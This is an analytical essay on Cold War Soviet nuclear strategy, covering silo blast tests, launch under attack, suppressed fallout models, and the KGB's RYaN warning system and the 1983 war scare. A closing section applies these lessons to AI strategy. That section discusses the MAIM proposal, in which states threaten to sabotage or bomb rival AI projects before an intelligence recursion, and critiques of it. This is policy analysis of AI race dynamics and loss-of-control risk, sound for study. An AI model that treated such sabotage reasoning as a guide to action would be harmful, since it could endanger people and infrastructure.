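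The concern about accuracy was sound. In the usual formula for attacking a hardened target, a weapon's effectiveness rises with the two-thirds power of its yield and falls with the square of its average miss distance, so halving the miss distance has the same effect as multiplying the yield by eight. Differences in accuracy can therefore make two countries with equal numbers of missiles very unequal.

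Soviet planners concluded that the nuclear balance would be stable only if the Soviet Union was ahead. Hines found that they wanted superiority mainly for security, since informed officers did not think anyone could win a nuclear war in a meaningful sense. Danilevich said the Soviets had pursued superiority "just like you did". But two countries cannot both be ahead, and if each insists on having 10% more weapons than the other, ten rounds of overtaking turn 1,000 weapons into about 2,600, while whoever is behind still feels unsafe. By the early 1980s the Soviets had reached parity and led in some categories, yet nearly all the interviewees remembered believing that the United States was preparing to strike first.

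Danilevich also distrusted strategic calculations. If war were a matter of calculation, he said, one side would work out the correlation of forces, the Soviet term for the overall balance of strength, and invite the other to surrender. He regarded assured destruction as a theoretical conclusion, because in a real war "you might not find the man who will press that button". Amadae found the same problem with the American threat to retaliate. Danilevich's solution, like Schlesinger's, was better weapons and control systems and more options.

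### Soviet game theory and operations research

The Soviets had a great deal of formal analysis. According to *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024), the Leningrad mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev published his first introduction to game theory in 1955, eleven years after von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, and the subject was firmly established by the time Morgenstern visited Moscow in 1966. *Russian Contributions to Game Theory and Equilibrium Theory* describes Vorob'ev's early papers, which include work on finding all the equilibrium points of matrix games. He gave a talk titled "The present state of the theory of games" at the field's first national conference, in Yerevan in November 1968, and published a survey under the same title in 1970.

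Soviet game theory stayed mostly within mathematics. *Game theory modeling for the Cold War on both sides of the Iron Curtain* finds that it developed later than Western game theory and leaned more towards operations research and central planning. Even in economic planning, attempts to apply it were too few and too inconclusive to have influenced policy. Using it in politics was ideologically difficult. Soviet authors attacked Western strategists for applying it to international conflict, and Marxists had an obvious reason to object to a theory that treats a capitalist and a socialist state as interchangeable players.

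Operations research gained acceptance more easily because the armed forces wanted it. *L.V.Kantorovich and Linear Programming* (2007), a memoir about the Soviet founder of linear programming, recalls that military interest won support for many mathematical ideas in the 1950s. It also recalls that specialists at a Defence Ministry institute were sceptical in 1957 because they had heard too many official boasts about Russian inventions. By the 1970s officers were discussing these methods in the secret edition of the General Staff's journal, *Military Thought*. CIA's *The Use of Mathematical Research Methods in Military Matters* (1976) translates an article on using probability, game theory, queueing theory and linear programming to judge weapons and prepare decisions. CIA's *The Theory of Logical-Mathematical Military Actions* (1978) translates another, on using simulation to find the best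 use of forces. The agency's covering memorandum described that article as theoretical and speculative.

These articles show interest in the methods, but not that anyone used them to make a decision. The best witness on whether anyone did is Tsygichko, whose interviews describe two sets of calculations that were treated very differently.

### The silo tests

Tsygichko, an artillery officer, joined the General Staff in 1964 and worked on a series of tests over the next two years at Semipalatinsk, the nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The testers put real missiles in silos built to operational standards. They buried conventional explosives between 20 metres and more than a kilometre from the silos to simulate ground-level nuclear explosions, and hid the work from American satellites under a screen that may have covered a square kilometre.

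Soviet analysts counted a missile as destroyed if its crew could not launch it within the required time and hit the target. The time allowed was then a matter of hours. Silos were very fragile by that standard. Even distant explosions jammed the doors, and in some kinds of ground a blast a kilometre away could push the whole silo three metres out of the earth. One warhead could usually disable two silos less than two kilometres apart. Tsygichko then used data from earlier nuclear tests to compare air bursts with ground bursts, and found that air bursts were only 15 to 25% as effective.

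He helped to brief the General Staff in 1966. The Soviets began to space their silos more widely and to develop mobile missiles. Satellite photographs seemed to show that American silos had weak covers and stood close to one another and to their control centres. Soviet scientists assumed that American scientists were competent and had run similar tests. The Soviets therefore concluded that the United States must know its missiles could not survive an attack, and must intend to fire them first. For the next two decades, internal Soviet papers routinely called American land-based missiles first-strike weapons.

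The Americans had in fact used a different test of success. Hines explains that they counted a Soviet silo as destroyed only if the damage was permanent and visible to satellites, which favoured air bursts that wrecked the door. Soviet analysts counted a missile as lost even if its silo door had only jammed, while the Americans counted it as surviving. This was RAND's specification problem again, except that each side also assumed that the other used the same measure. American analysts did not see why the Soviets were so worried about their silos, and read the Soviet effort to launch faster as preparation for a first strike.

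Part of Tsygichko's account is doubtful, because Minuteman silos stood several kilometres apart. The photographs he remembered may have shown the older Titan I sites, which grouped three silos around one control centre. The Soviet conclusion was partly right, but for the wrong reason. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) point out in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that the SIOP did include an option to preempt.

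### Launching before the warheads land

In the 1960s the Soviets expected to have to preempt an American attack. Danilevich said that crews needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and another two or three to fit the warhead, while an American missile could arrive in about half an hour. The Soviets therefore could not count on firing back. Older commanders also remembered June 1941, when Hitler's surprise attack caught the Soviet army unprepared. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister from 1967 to 1976, thought that planning to retaliate meant waiting to be hit on the head again. He delayed the hardening of silos, cancelled a mobile missile in 1968, and preferred to spend the money on more missiles.

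In July 1969 the Defence Council, the top body for military policy, met near Yalta to choose between two new missiles. One carried six warheads, and the other carried four but was more likely to survive an attack. Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician and president of the Academy of Sciences, argued that the real choice was between planning to strike first and planning to strike second, and that only a force able to strike second would deter the Americans. Brezhnev, the party leader, could not decide, so the Soviet Union built both missiles and adopted Keldysh's principle of planning to strike second. When an official brought the document for signature, Grechko, the defence minister, left his country house by the back door and stayed away for hours.

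Keldysh made the same case for protected forces as Wohlstetter, whether or not he had read Wohlstetter's work. The Soviets left the meeting with a compromise, launch under attack, which means firing after detecting an enemy launch but before the warheads land. Hines's witnesses disagree about the dates. The leadership accepted the idea in principle in 1969, the technology made it possible in the mid to late 1970s, and it became a formal option around 1981.

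Korobushin, who was responsible for the Rocket Forces' control systems, gave the timings.

| Step | Time left before the first American warhead lands |
| --- | --- |
| Satellites detect the launch | About 30 minutes |
| Radar confirms where the missiles are heading | About 14 minutes |
| Leaders give the order, after ten minutes' thought | About 4 minutes |
| The order reaches every launch site in 13 seconds, and missiles leave 60 seconds later | Just under 3 minutes |

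Waiting to retaliate until after an attack looked hopeless. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the Rocket Forces' science committee, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles after a full attack because the command network would collapse. The Rocket Forces' institute estimated 10%. With 1,400 missiles, that means 28 or 140. Under Schelling's formula, a government that would lose nearly everything by waiting has enough reason to fire on a moderate suspicion of attack.

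Launch under attack was probably safer than preemption, since it required an actual launch and not just a guess about American intentions. But it depended on the warning system, which Danilevich said had many times given signals that could have been mistaken for an attack. Missiles launched on a false alarm could not be called back, as bombers could under the fail-safe rule.

The Soviet military never entirely gave up preemption. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told Hines and colleagues that it remained the basic Soviet posture because knowledgeable people did not believe the force could survive an attack. Batenin said that in Europe, if the Soviets detected NATO fitting warheads and preparing to fire, they would try to strike NATO's launchers with nuclear weapons first. They listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real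 order.

### The models that Marshal Kulikov suppressed

The success of the silo work made the General Staff enthusiastic about modelling, and Tsygichko went on to head a department that modelled war in Europe. His calculations showed that nuclear weapons would slow an offensive, whereas officers had expected them to speed it up from 20–30 kilometres a day to 40–50.

The Soviet war plan included a nuclear strike on every NATO airfield. In 1972 and 1973 Tsygichko's institute calculated where the fallout would go. The prevailing winds in Europe blow east, so the worst contamination would fall on the Warsaw Pact's own troops, their supply lines in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. The Pact would soon have had great difficulty continuing the war. The General Staff's operations directorate and the institute spent another six months checking the model and confirmed the result.

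The analysts also asked how much nuclear fighting an offensive could survive. They modelled a Soviet front (a group of armies) and its NATO opponent, starting with each side using 20% of its available weapons, and kept lowering the share to find a level at which the advance could continue. They stopped at 2%, but even then all movement ceased for two days while the surviving commanders worked out what they had left, and it was uncertain whether the offensive could resume.

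The result depended partly on the blast pressure assumed to be lethal. Soviet scientists had concluded from tests on dogs that 7 pounds per square inch was lethal, while American scientists put the average threshold at 40. Soviet calculations therefore counted soldiers as killed much further from each explosion. General Makhmut Gareev, using his own method, predicted losses low enough for operations to continue. He had reasonable grounds for disagreement, but by 1993 he was telling Hines that the modelling had shown operations would halt. The finding about fallout depended much less on the lethal pressure because it was based on the wind.

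In 1973 Tsygichko briefed Marshal Viktor Kulikov, then chief of the General Staff. Kulikov told him to change the conclusions or retire. Tsygichko had a doctorate and felt secure enough to refuse. He kept his job, but the General Staff classified the findings so highly that hardly anyone could read them. Tsygichko was sure Kulikov knew they were right. Accepting them would have meant admitting that nobody could win a nuclear war. That would have contradicted Marxist-Leninist teaching and undermined the case for a vast weapons programme and thousands of officers' posts.

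Suppression was dangerous because it kept the facts from the men who would have fought the war. Exercise maps still showed fallout as neat, balloon-shaped patches that an army could drive around. Tsygichko recalled field commanders who talked of attacking "to the thunder of nuclear strikes". A general who believed those maps had less reason to hesitate before asking for nuclear weapons, although only political leaders could release them.

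The findings gradually influenced strategy. By 1981 the General Staff had concluded that nuclear use in Europe would be catastrophic and would hinder Soviet operations. Hines's chronology traces this judgement to the 1973 analysis. Danilevich's three-volume work set out how to defeat NATO with conventional forces, which were to advance about 500 kilometres in the first five to seven days. New SS-20 missiles, which were mobile and accurate, were meant to deter NATO from using nuclear weapons to avoid defeat.

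Soviet generals had stopped wanting to use nuclear weapons, but Batenin thought the SS-20 had made it possible to contemplate war on the scale they planned. The plan also assumed that NATO would lose quickly without using nuclear weapons, though NATO had promised to use them if it was losing. If NATO began preparing to do so, the Soviets meant to strike first. They doubted Western ideas about escalation, but their own plan relied on controlling it.

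### Brezhnev's button

Some calculations reached the Soviet leadership. In 1968 Iurii Mozzhorin, the head of the main missile institute, presented Grechko and others with results showing that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. According to Danilevich, Brezhnev, Grechko and the prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, took part in a 1972 exercise that simulated an American first strike. In the simulation, the strike killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85% of the country's industry. Brezhnev was then given a button to press to order retaliation. He was pale and sweating, his hand trembled, and he asked Grechko more than once, "this is definitely an exercise?"

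Danilevich said that the political leaders never took part in another nuclear exercise while he was on the General Staff, and never again asked seriously about nuclear strategy. The staff did not circulate the results. Later models used higher failure and miss rates for American warheads, which produced less alarming totals.

Brezhnev's reaction resembles that of the American officials in the Berlin games, who would not use one nuclear weapon even in a simulation. As far as anyone recorded, he had no theory of deterrence or taboo to guide him, only an estimate of the dead and a button to press. The estimate was itself formal analysis, and it probably made him more cautious. But a leader who then avoids the subject is also badly prepared for a real alarm, when he would have ten minutes to decide.

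Danilevich recalled that in the early 1980s Fidel Castro pressed Moscow to take a harder line against the United States, including possible nuclear strikes. Castro dropped the idea after Soviet experts explained their estimate of what those strikes would do to Cuba's environment.

### What the factories wanted

The analysts had even less influence over how many missiles the country built. In 1974 Vitalii Shabanov, a general in charge of armaments, asked Tsygichko's institute to calculate which weapons would give the most fighting power for the money, much like the systems analysis McNamara's staff practised. Shabanov found the recommendations sound but could not use them because they threatened the armed services and the arms manufacturers. Tsygichko also sat in on two reviews of proposed weapons. One board approved its weapon and the other rejected its own, but both weapons went into production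 on schedule.

Hines concluded that the manufacturers, through their allies in the Communist Party's Central Committee, usually decided what to build, and they needed to keep production lines moving. At one point the Soviet Union had up to twelve types of intercontinental missile in service, partly because nobody wanted to disappoint a design bureau. Kataev described a factory director who asked Dmitrii Ustinov, Grechko's successor as defence minister, to take a few dozen extra missiles. Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them, but took them after the director replied, "how will we feed the workers?"

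Some of the Soviet stockpile was built to preserve jobs, but American analysts assumed that the generals ordered what they needed, and saw the stockpile as evidence of a plan to fight and win a nuclear war. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded by the jobs explanation, according to Burr and Savranskaya. He had some reason for doubt, since Grechko wanted large numbers of missiles for military reasons, and planners who believe that superiority brings safety seldom turn down extra weapons. The manufacturers' influence probably explains the duplication in the force better than it explains the force's size.

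### How far to trust the interviews

Hines's witnesses were recalling events from ten to thirty years earlier, and he often had notes but no recording. Kataev insisted that the American MX missile dated from the 1960s, about a decade too early. The witnesses also had interests to protect. Their country had just lost the Cold War, so they had reason to present themselves as peaceful. Officers could blame the manufacturers for the cost of the arms race, and an analyst whose superiors had buried his work could welcome evidence that he had been right.

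The Soviet accounts contradict one another on important matters. Korobushin said the Soviets had deployed Dead Hand, a system that could order a retaliatory launch automatically if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leaders were dead. Surikov, who said he had helped to design it, said the military had rejected the automatic trigger on Korobushin's own advice. Tsygichko's accounts also conflict with each other. In 1990 he said that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, left military matters to the generals, and that Kulikov had suppressed his findings. In later accounts, he said that Central Committee officials ran military policy and rejected the findings after the General Staff had accepted them. He may have been describing different studies, or different stages of the same one.

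Documents could settle some of this, but Hines could get almost nothing from the Soviet archives for the years after 1963. Instead, he asked different people the same questions, separately where possible, and went back to the best informed. Some outside evidence supports their accounts. Lectures that an Afghan colonel copied out at the General Staff Academy between 1973 and 1975 describe a retaliatory strike launched before the American missiles land. East German records of Warsaw Pact exercises include Soviet nuclear strikes, which the German Defence Ministry took as a plan to use nuclear weapons first. The historian Beatrice Heuser found from the same records that the strikes followed signs that NATO was preparing its own.

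The general picture is more reliable than any single story. Men who disagreed about Dead Hand or selective strikes agreed that they had feared an American first strike and doubted their own forces could survive one. Danilevich is the only source for the story of Brezhnev's trembling hand, and Tsygichko is the only source for his own confrontation with Kulikov.

### Caution without the theory

Soviet leaders avoided nuclear war without a theory of escalation, so avoiding it did not require one. Fear of the consequences seems to have been enough for both Brezhnev and Kennedy. This counts against any claim that American strategists kept the peace by teaching leaders to be careful.

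It is harder to say whether the theory would have made the Soviet posture safer. Schelling's argument that each side should want the other's missiles to be safe from attack had no place in a doctrine of superiority, and the Soviets built large, accurate missiles that threatened American silos. But American planners knew the argument, and the United States still built such missiles and kept a plan to preempt. The Soviet posture owed more to slow early missiles, poor communications and the memory of the German invasion in 1941, and would probably have been much the same if Soviet officers had studied Schelling. Where the Soviets did behave as American arms controllers hoped, a Soviet scientist may deserve the credit. Gregorii Kornienko, a former deputy foreign minister, believed that Keldysh had persuaded Brezhnev not to compete with the United States in large-scale missile defence.

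Calculation did affect Soviet policy, but the silo tests changed it much faster than the fallout models did. Commanders were evidently much more willing to accept analysis showing that they needed new weapons than analysis showing that their existing ones were useless.

By the early 1980s, launch under attack was itself becoming hard to carry out. In late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. According to Danilevich, they could reach vital Soviet targets in six minutes. The radar timetable had allowed Soviet leaders ten minutes just to decide. They now needed warning of an attack before it was launched, and the KGB was already trying to get such warning with the help of a computer.

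## The KGB's computer model and the war scare of 1983

The KGB had started looking for such warning more than two years before the Pershings arrived. In March 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told his officers in a secret speech that their aim was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", above all preparations for a nuclear strike. He repeated the order in May with Brezhnev present. The National Security Archive (2018) published both speeches from the Ukrainian KGB's files. The effort became known as Operation RYaN (or RYAN), from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

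RYaN had two parts, which writers often treat as one. Agents abroad watched for a fixed list of signs that the West was preparing to attack. A computer model in Moscow compared the overall strength of the two sides, and the KGB hoped it would show when the United States might be tempted to attack.

### The list of signs

A missile that arrived in six minutes would give little warning, but the KGB thought that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself. In February 1983 it sent its stations in NATO countries a list of twenty tasks, such as finding out where leaders would shelter and how much blood the blood banks held. Officers had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

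By November 1984 the list had grown to 292 signs covering politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents this catalogue with related files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. Some signs made sense, such as orders to deploy nuclear weapons. Others were a full car park at the White House, officials suddenly leaving a dinner together, or the mass slaughter of livestock. In 1984 the KGB set aside 300 posts for the work, and in 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the signs.

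In his part of *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA officer, calls the scheme anachronistic because it suited an age when countries needed weeks to mobilise, whereas a third of American strategic forces were always on alert. He suspects that the KGB was reusing lessons from Hitler's attack in 1941. Several of its warning signs also matched how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared for war.

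### The model

Most of what is known about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a top-secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the president on intelligence. The board interviewed more than 75 American and British officials for the report, which the government declassified in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

By the board's account, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and had it running in 1979. It contained 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, economic and political factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed it data, and the state planners contributed secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The model set American strength at 100 and scored the Soviet Union relative to that. The Politburo reportedly received the results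 once a month.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
| --- | --- |
| 70 | A desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model gave for 1984 |
| 40 | The critical level, below which the KGB would tell the leaders that it could not guarantee the country's security |

The report also includes a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within weeks of its score falling below 40. The source of the claim is redacted in the declassified text. Such an attack would have been preventive rather than preemptive, because a low score is not evidence that an enemy is about to strike.

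### How such a system misleads

The score depended on the weight given to each factor. Suppose that Soviet strength is 80% of American strength in weapons, 50% in industry and 30% in technology. If weapons count for half of the total, industry for 30% and technology for 20%, the score is 61, which is safe. If weapons and technology swap weights, the score falls to 46, close to the critical level, although neither side has built or lost a missile. Advisers were telling Andropov in 1981 that the country would keep falling behind in economic power and science. People who believed this had good reason to give technology a heavy weight, which would have lowered the score and made it reflect their own pessimism.

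The choice of factors was just as doubtful. Labour and industry matter in a four-year war, but deterring a nuclear attack depends on how many weapons survive it. American simulations that the board cites suggest that, after a surprise attack, the Soviets could still have delivered roughly 1,500 warheads, about a quarter of the 6,100 they thought they needed. McNamara had thought 400 large warheads enough to ruin the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could therefore have scored 45 and still been able to deter an attack.

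The score could also fall without any hostile act. If Soviet strength grew by 2% a year and American strength by 4%, a score of 50 would drop to about 45 in five years, even though the Soviet Union grew stronger every year. The KGB read such a fall as danger because its analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority. The model could not test this assumption, and past American behavior was evidence against it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and a large lead in missiles in 1961, and it did not attack either time.

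The number of signs reported can also rise when only the reporting has changed. If each of the 226 signs the Stasi could cover had a 5% chance of turning up in an ordinary fortnight for innocent reasons, about eleven would appear every fortnight in peacetime. If headquarters praised officers who found signs, and they became less strict about what counted, the chance might rise to 10% and the number to about 23. Moscow would then see the apparent evidence of war preparations double.

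Something similar happened in London, where most KGB officers doubted that an attack was coming. Two of them complained to the station chief, suspecting that the station's own alarmist reports were partly to blame. The station kept sending material anyway. Someone passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, and in March 1984 Moscow singled it out as especially interesting. That month the station also sent a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise, using information from a British newspaper. Oleg Gordievsky, an officer there who was secretly working for Britain, called this "a vicious circle".

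Fischer found no evidence that the KGB had ranked or weighted the 292 signs, or decided how many would amount to a warning. In practice, whether the signs looked like a warning would have depended on what the person reading the reports already believed. If the signs seen in some fortnight were twenty times as likely before an attack as in ordinary times, an analyst who had put the chance of attack at 1 in 10,000 should raise it to about 1 in 500, but one who had put it at 10% should raise it to 69%.

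Some senior intelligence officers saw the risk of misjudgment. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, spoke to the East Germans about "the problem of not getting deceived". Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence, wanted constant checks on whether a development really amounted to a crisis.

### Able Archer

In the autumn of 1983 the American and Soviet governments were on very bad terms. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The first Pershing missiles were about to arrive, and Andropov, the Soviet leader, was seriously ill.

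NATO held its yearly exercise Able Archer from 7 to 11 November 1983. Some accounts start it on the 2nd, but Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) corrects this using a US Air Force report written at the time. Headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons in an imaginary war that the Soviets had started and that ended with an all-out NATO nuclear attack. That year's exercise used new message formats and simulated moving forces from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier exercises had started at general alert. Some American crews also rolled aircraft carrying realistic dummy warheads out of their hangars.

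The Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland reacted more strongly than they had to earlier exercises. From 4 to 10 November they stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some aircraft stood at thirty minutes' readiness around the clock. On 8 or 9 November Moscow asked its KGB stations in Western Europe about alerts at American bases. The Soviet alert was over by the 11th. The flights stopped three days before the exercise began, so the Soviets had evidently planned some of these precautions in advance.

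General Leonard Perroots, the chief of intelligence for the American air forces in Europe, saw reports of the Soviet alert and recommended against raising American readiness in response. He did not know how frightened the Soviets might be. In January 1989, as he retired from running the Defense Intelligence Agency, he circulated a letter in which he asked what might have happened if the Americans had begun their own alert. Each side's precautions might then have confirmed the other's fears, as in Schelling's model of surprise attack.

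### How near was Moscow to striking?

American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, and that their talk of war was propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and it thought some of their forces had been preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike. But it admitted that it was hard to gauge how worried they had been, and that American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war.

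The board most criticised the analysts' reasoning. It wanted them to weigh both the probability of each explanation and the harm from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose that dismissing a real Soviet fear would do 100 units of harm, and that toning down an exercise needlessly would do 5. Caution is then the better choice if the chance that the fear is real exceeds about 5%. Schelling's threshold for striking first comes from the same kind of calculation, but here the calculation favours restraint.

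The historian Simon Miles thinks the danger is largely a myth. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he uses East German, Czech and other Warsaw Pact archives to argue that RYaN was still a research project in November 1983. A month earlier Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, had told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The story that RYaN turned Able Archer into a crisis comes mainly from Gordievsky, and none of the documents he smuggled out links the two. In their memoirs, Soviet officials recall the Korean airliner incident as the most dangerous moment of those years and don't mention Able Archer.

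There is also good evidence from the time that Soviet leaders were calmer than their propaganda. Andropov told the head of the Stasi in July 1981 that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war", though he added that he might be wrong. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that he doubted the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without good reason, and said that their allies would hold them back.

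Miles is persuasive about the signs but less so about the model. His documents describe a system for processing agents' reports, which the East Germans began collecting systematically only in 1985, whereas the board describes an older index of national strength. Gordievsky also reported a large computer model of the correlation of forces, though he placed it in the Ministry of Defence. The index could have been running while the KGB was still arguing about blood banks, but the KGB's archives remain closed, so researchers cannot check whether it was.

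The strongest evidence of danger is what the Soviet air units did, and it does not depend on RYaN. The National Security Archive also cites Viktor Yesin, then an officer in the Strategic Rocket Forces, who recalled that his unit and others went on combat alert but never came close to launching. It also cites Dmitrii Ustinov, the defence minister, who said publicly that November that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from preparations for a real attack. Ustinov was campaigning against the new missiles, so his statement is weak evidence of what he believed. The Archive takes the war scare seriously but acknowledges that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch.

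In November 2025, the National Security Archive (2025) republished fifteen pages that the State Department had deleted from its official history. They include the letter in which Perroots wrote that the alert of the Soviet air army in Poland had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In a reply, also deleted, two CIA officials called the alert "a worrisome episode". The Archive also published for the first time a CIA study that could not establish how far the war scare reflected a real fear of imminent war and how far parts of the Soviet system had used it for their own ends.

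The Soviets probably took serious precautions against an attack that their leaders thought unlikely, so a deliberate Soviet strike was not close. The danger would have grown quickly if Perroots had advised raising the alert level of US forces, or if an accident had happened while Soviet aircraft stood ready with nuclear weapons.

### What the model changed

No one has traced any military decision to the model. The board found no link between it and Soviet war plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had prepared for the score to fall below 40. But the board thought Soviet leaders, most of them trained as engineers, might have trusted a number that looked scientific. In 1988 American intelligence thought the results might have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

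Soviet policy in 1984 is the best evidence against a larger role for the model. Its score was then 45, only five points above the critical level, so leaders who relied on it should have been close to panic. But that November, Soviet leaders dropped their demand that the new American missiles leave Europe before arms talks could resume, and agreed to restart the talks in January.

The reporting also continued after the urgency faded. KGB officers in London and Moscow noticed the change by the middle of 1984, when the KGB created its new RYaN division. Monthly reports on signs of a surprise attack continued until at least April 1989, and the KGB closed the project only in late 1991. Wolf thought it all a "burdensome waste of time", but his service kept supplying reports.

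The Soviet armed forces did make important changes in those years. In 1980 missile submarines on duty had to be able to fire within four hours of an order, and by the middle of the decade they could do it in twenty minutes. These changes began before RYaN, and the vulnerability of Soviet forces is enough to explain them without the KGB's computer model.

RYaN may have had more effect on the American president than on the Soviet leaders. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, passed on Gordievsky's reports of Soviet anxiety during 1983 and 1984. He later recalled that Reagan thought the fears were either faked or too strange to worry about. Reagan's diary is better evidence of what he thought. On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer ended, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to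 attack.

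## How AI strategists use Cold War theory

The KGB wanted its index to warn Soviet leaders when they had fallen dangerously far behind the United States. Some writers on artificial intelligence now expect governments to make a similar judgement about each other's AI and act on it. They have in mind superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human ability at nearly every mental task, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match human ability.

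The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja have since defended it against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

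### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The threat is that if one country tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in the training of its AI models. They could then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers.

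Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, set out the reasoning in four steps, with the United States in the lead:

1. Whoever reaches superintelligence first can dominate everyone else.
2. China would rather risk war than be dominated, so it threatens sabotage.
3. The United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China.
4. Both countries therefore hold back.

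Hendrycks and his co-authors add that a state that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone, so its rivals have reason to interfere even if they trust its intentions.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government would lose 100 if a rival's AI project let the rival dominate it. Sabotaging the project would lose it 20 on average, because the rival might retaliate. If sabotage always works, the government should use it once it puts the chance that the project leads to domination above 20%. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold rises to 40%. The argument for sabotaging data centres has the same structure as the Cold War argument for preventive war against Soviet atomic plants.

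The threat also has to persuade the leading country to stop. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that it would, because the country would lose its programme whether it stopped or was sabotaged. Suppose it would gain 50 by winning the race and lose 10 by giving up its programme. If it would also lose only 10 from sabotage, racing is no worse than stopping, however likely sabotage is.

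Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the demand can be much narrower. A government could keep most of its AI programme and give up only the recursion. If its loss from doing so was 2 and its loss from sabotage was still 10, it should hold back once it thought sabotage more than about 87% likely. If sabotage also brought a risk of war that added 40 to the loss, the threshold would fall to 52%. The narrower demand can therefore deter a rival, but only one that is fairly sure the sabotage will come and will work. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a country determined to race, because protecting its data centres would use up money it could have spent on research.

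### Seeing the danger in time

A government can act on its threshold only if it knows roughly how far the other side has got. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that it often won't know. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing than its American rivals. Progress may also come in bursts, in many laboratories at once. Spying also looks hostile, since the same agents could be stealing the technology.

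Suppose that one suspicious project in twenty is really a bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 90% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless projects. An alarm would then be right only 32% of the time. A government whose threshold for attacking is a 20% chance of a real bid should still attack, though it would hit a harmless project about two times out of three. Its rival can work this out and may decide to attack first. Arnold describes such a spiral, which is close to Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

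An index of chips, electricity and data centres would be easy to compile, but it would rise every year in a growing industry regardless of anyone's intentions. It could increase fear, as the KGB's model might have done.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want governments to exchange information and verify where chips are and how they are used. They are right that intelligence agencies would watch rival laboratories anyway. But a government that has publicly promised to act at a certain point is under more pressure to act on a doubtful report than a government that has made no such promise.

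It is also unclear how much AI progress should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney compare this progress to slicing a salami, because a country can advance in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a clear enough line, and that deterrence can survive some vagueness. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threat.

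Nobody needs to make the attack in that example, but Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. The threat would require them to abandon that plan, which makes it closer to compellence than to deterrence. A vague demand would therefore be a serious weakness, as it was in the bombing of North Vietnam.

A fast recursion would make the problem worse. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. They say most projections give it months or years. MIRI's own post, *Refining MAIM* (2025), identifies the assumption that MAIM depends on, which is that outsiders can detect some stage of progress at which stopping a project would prevent what comes next.

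### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja have a good case that AI projects are exposed. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax" and say a powerful state could hold up the supply of the best chips for months or years.

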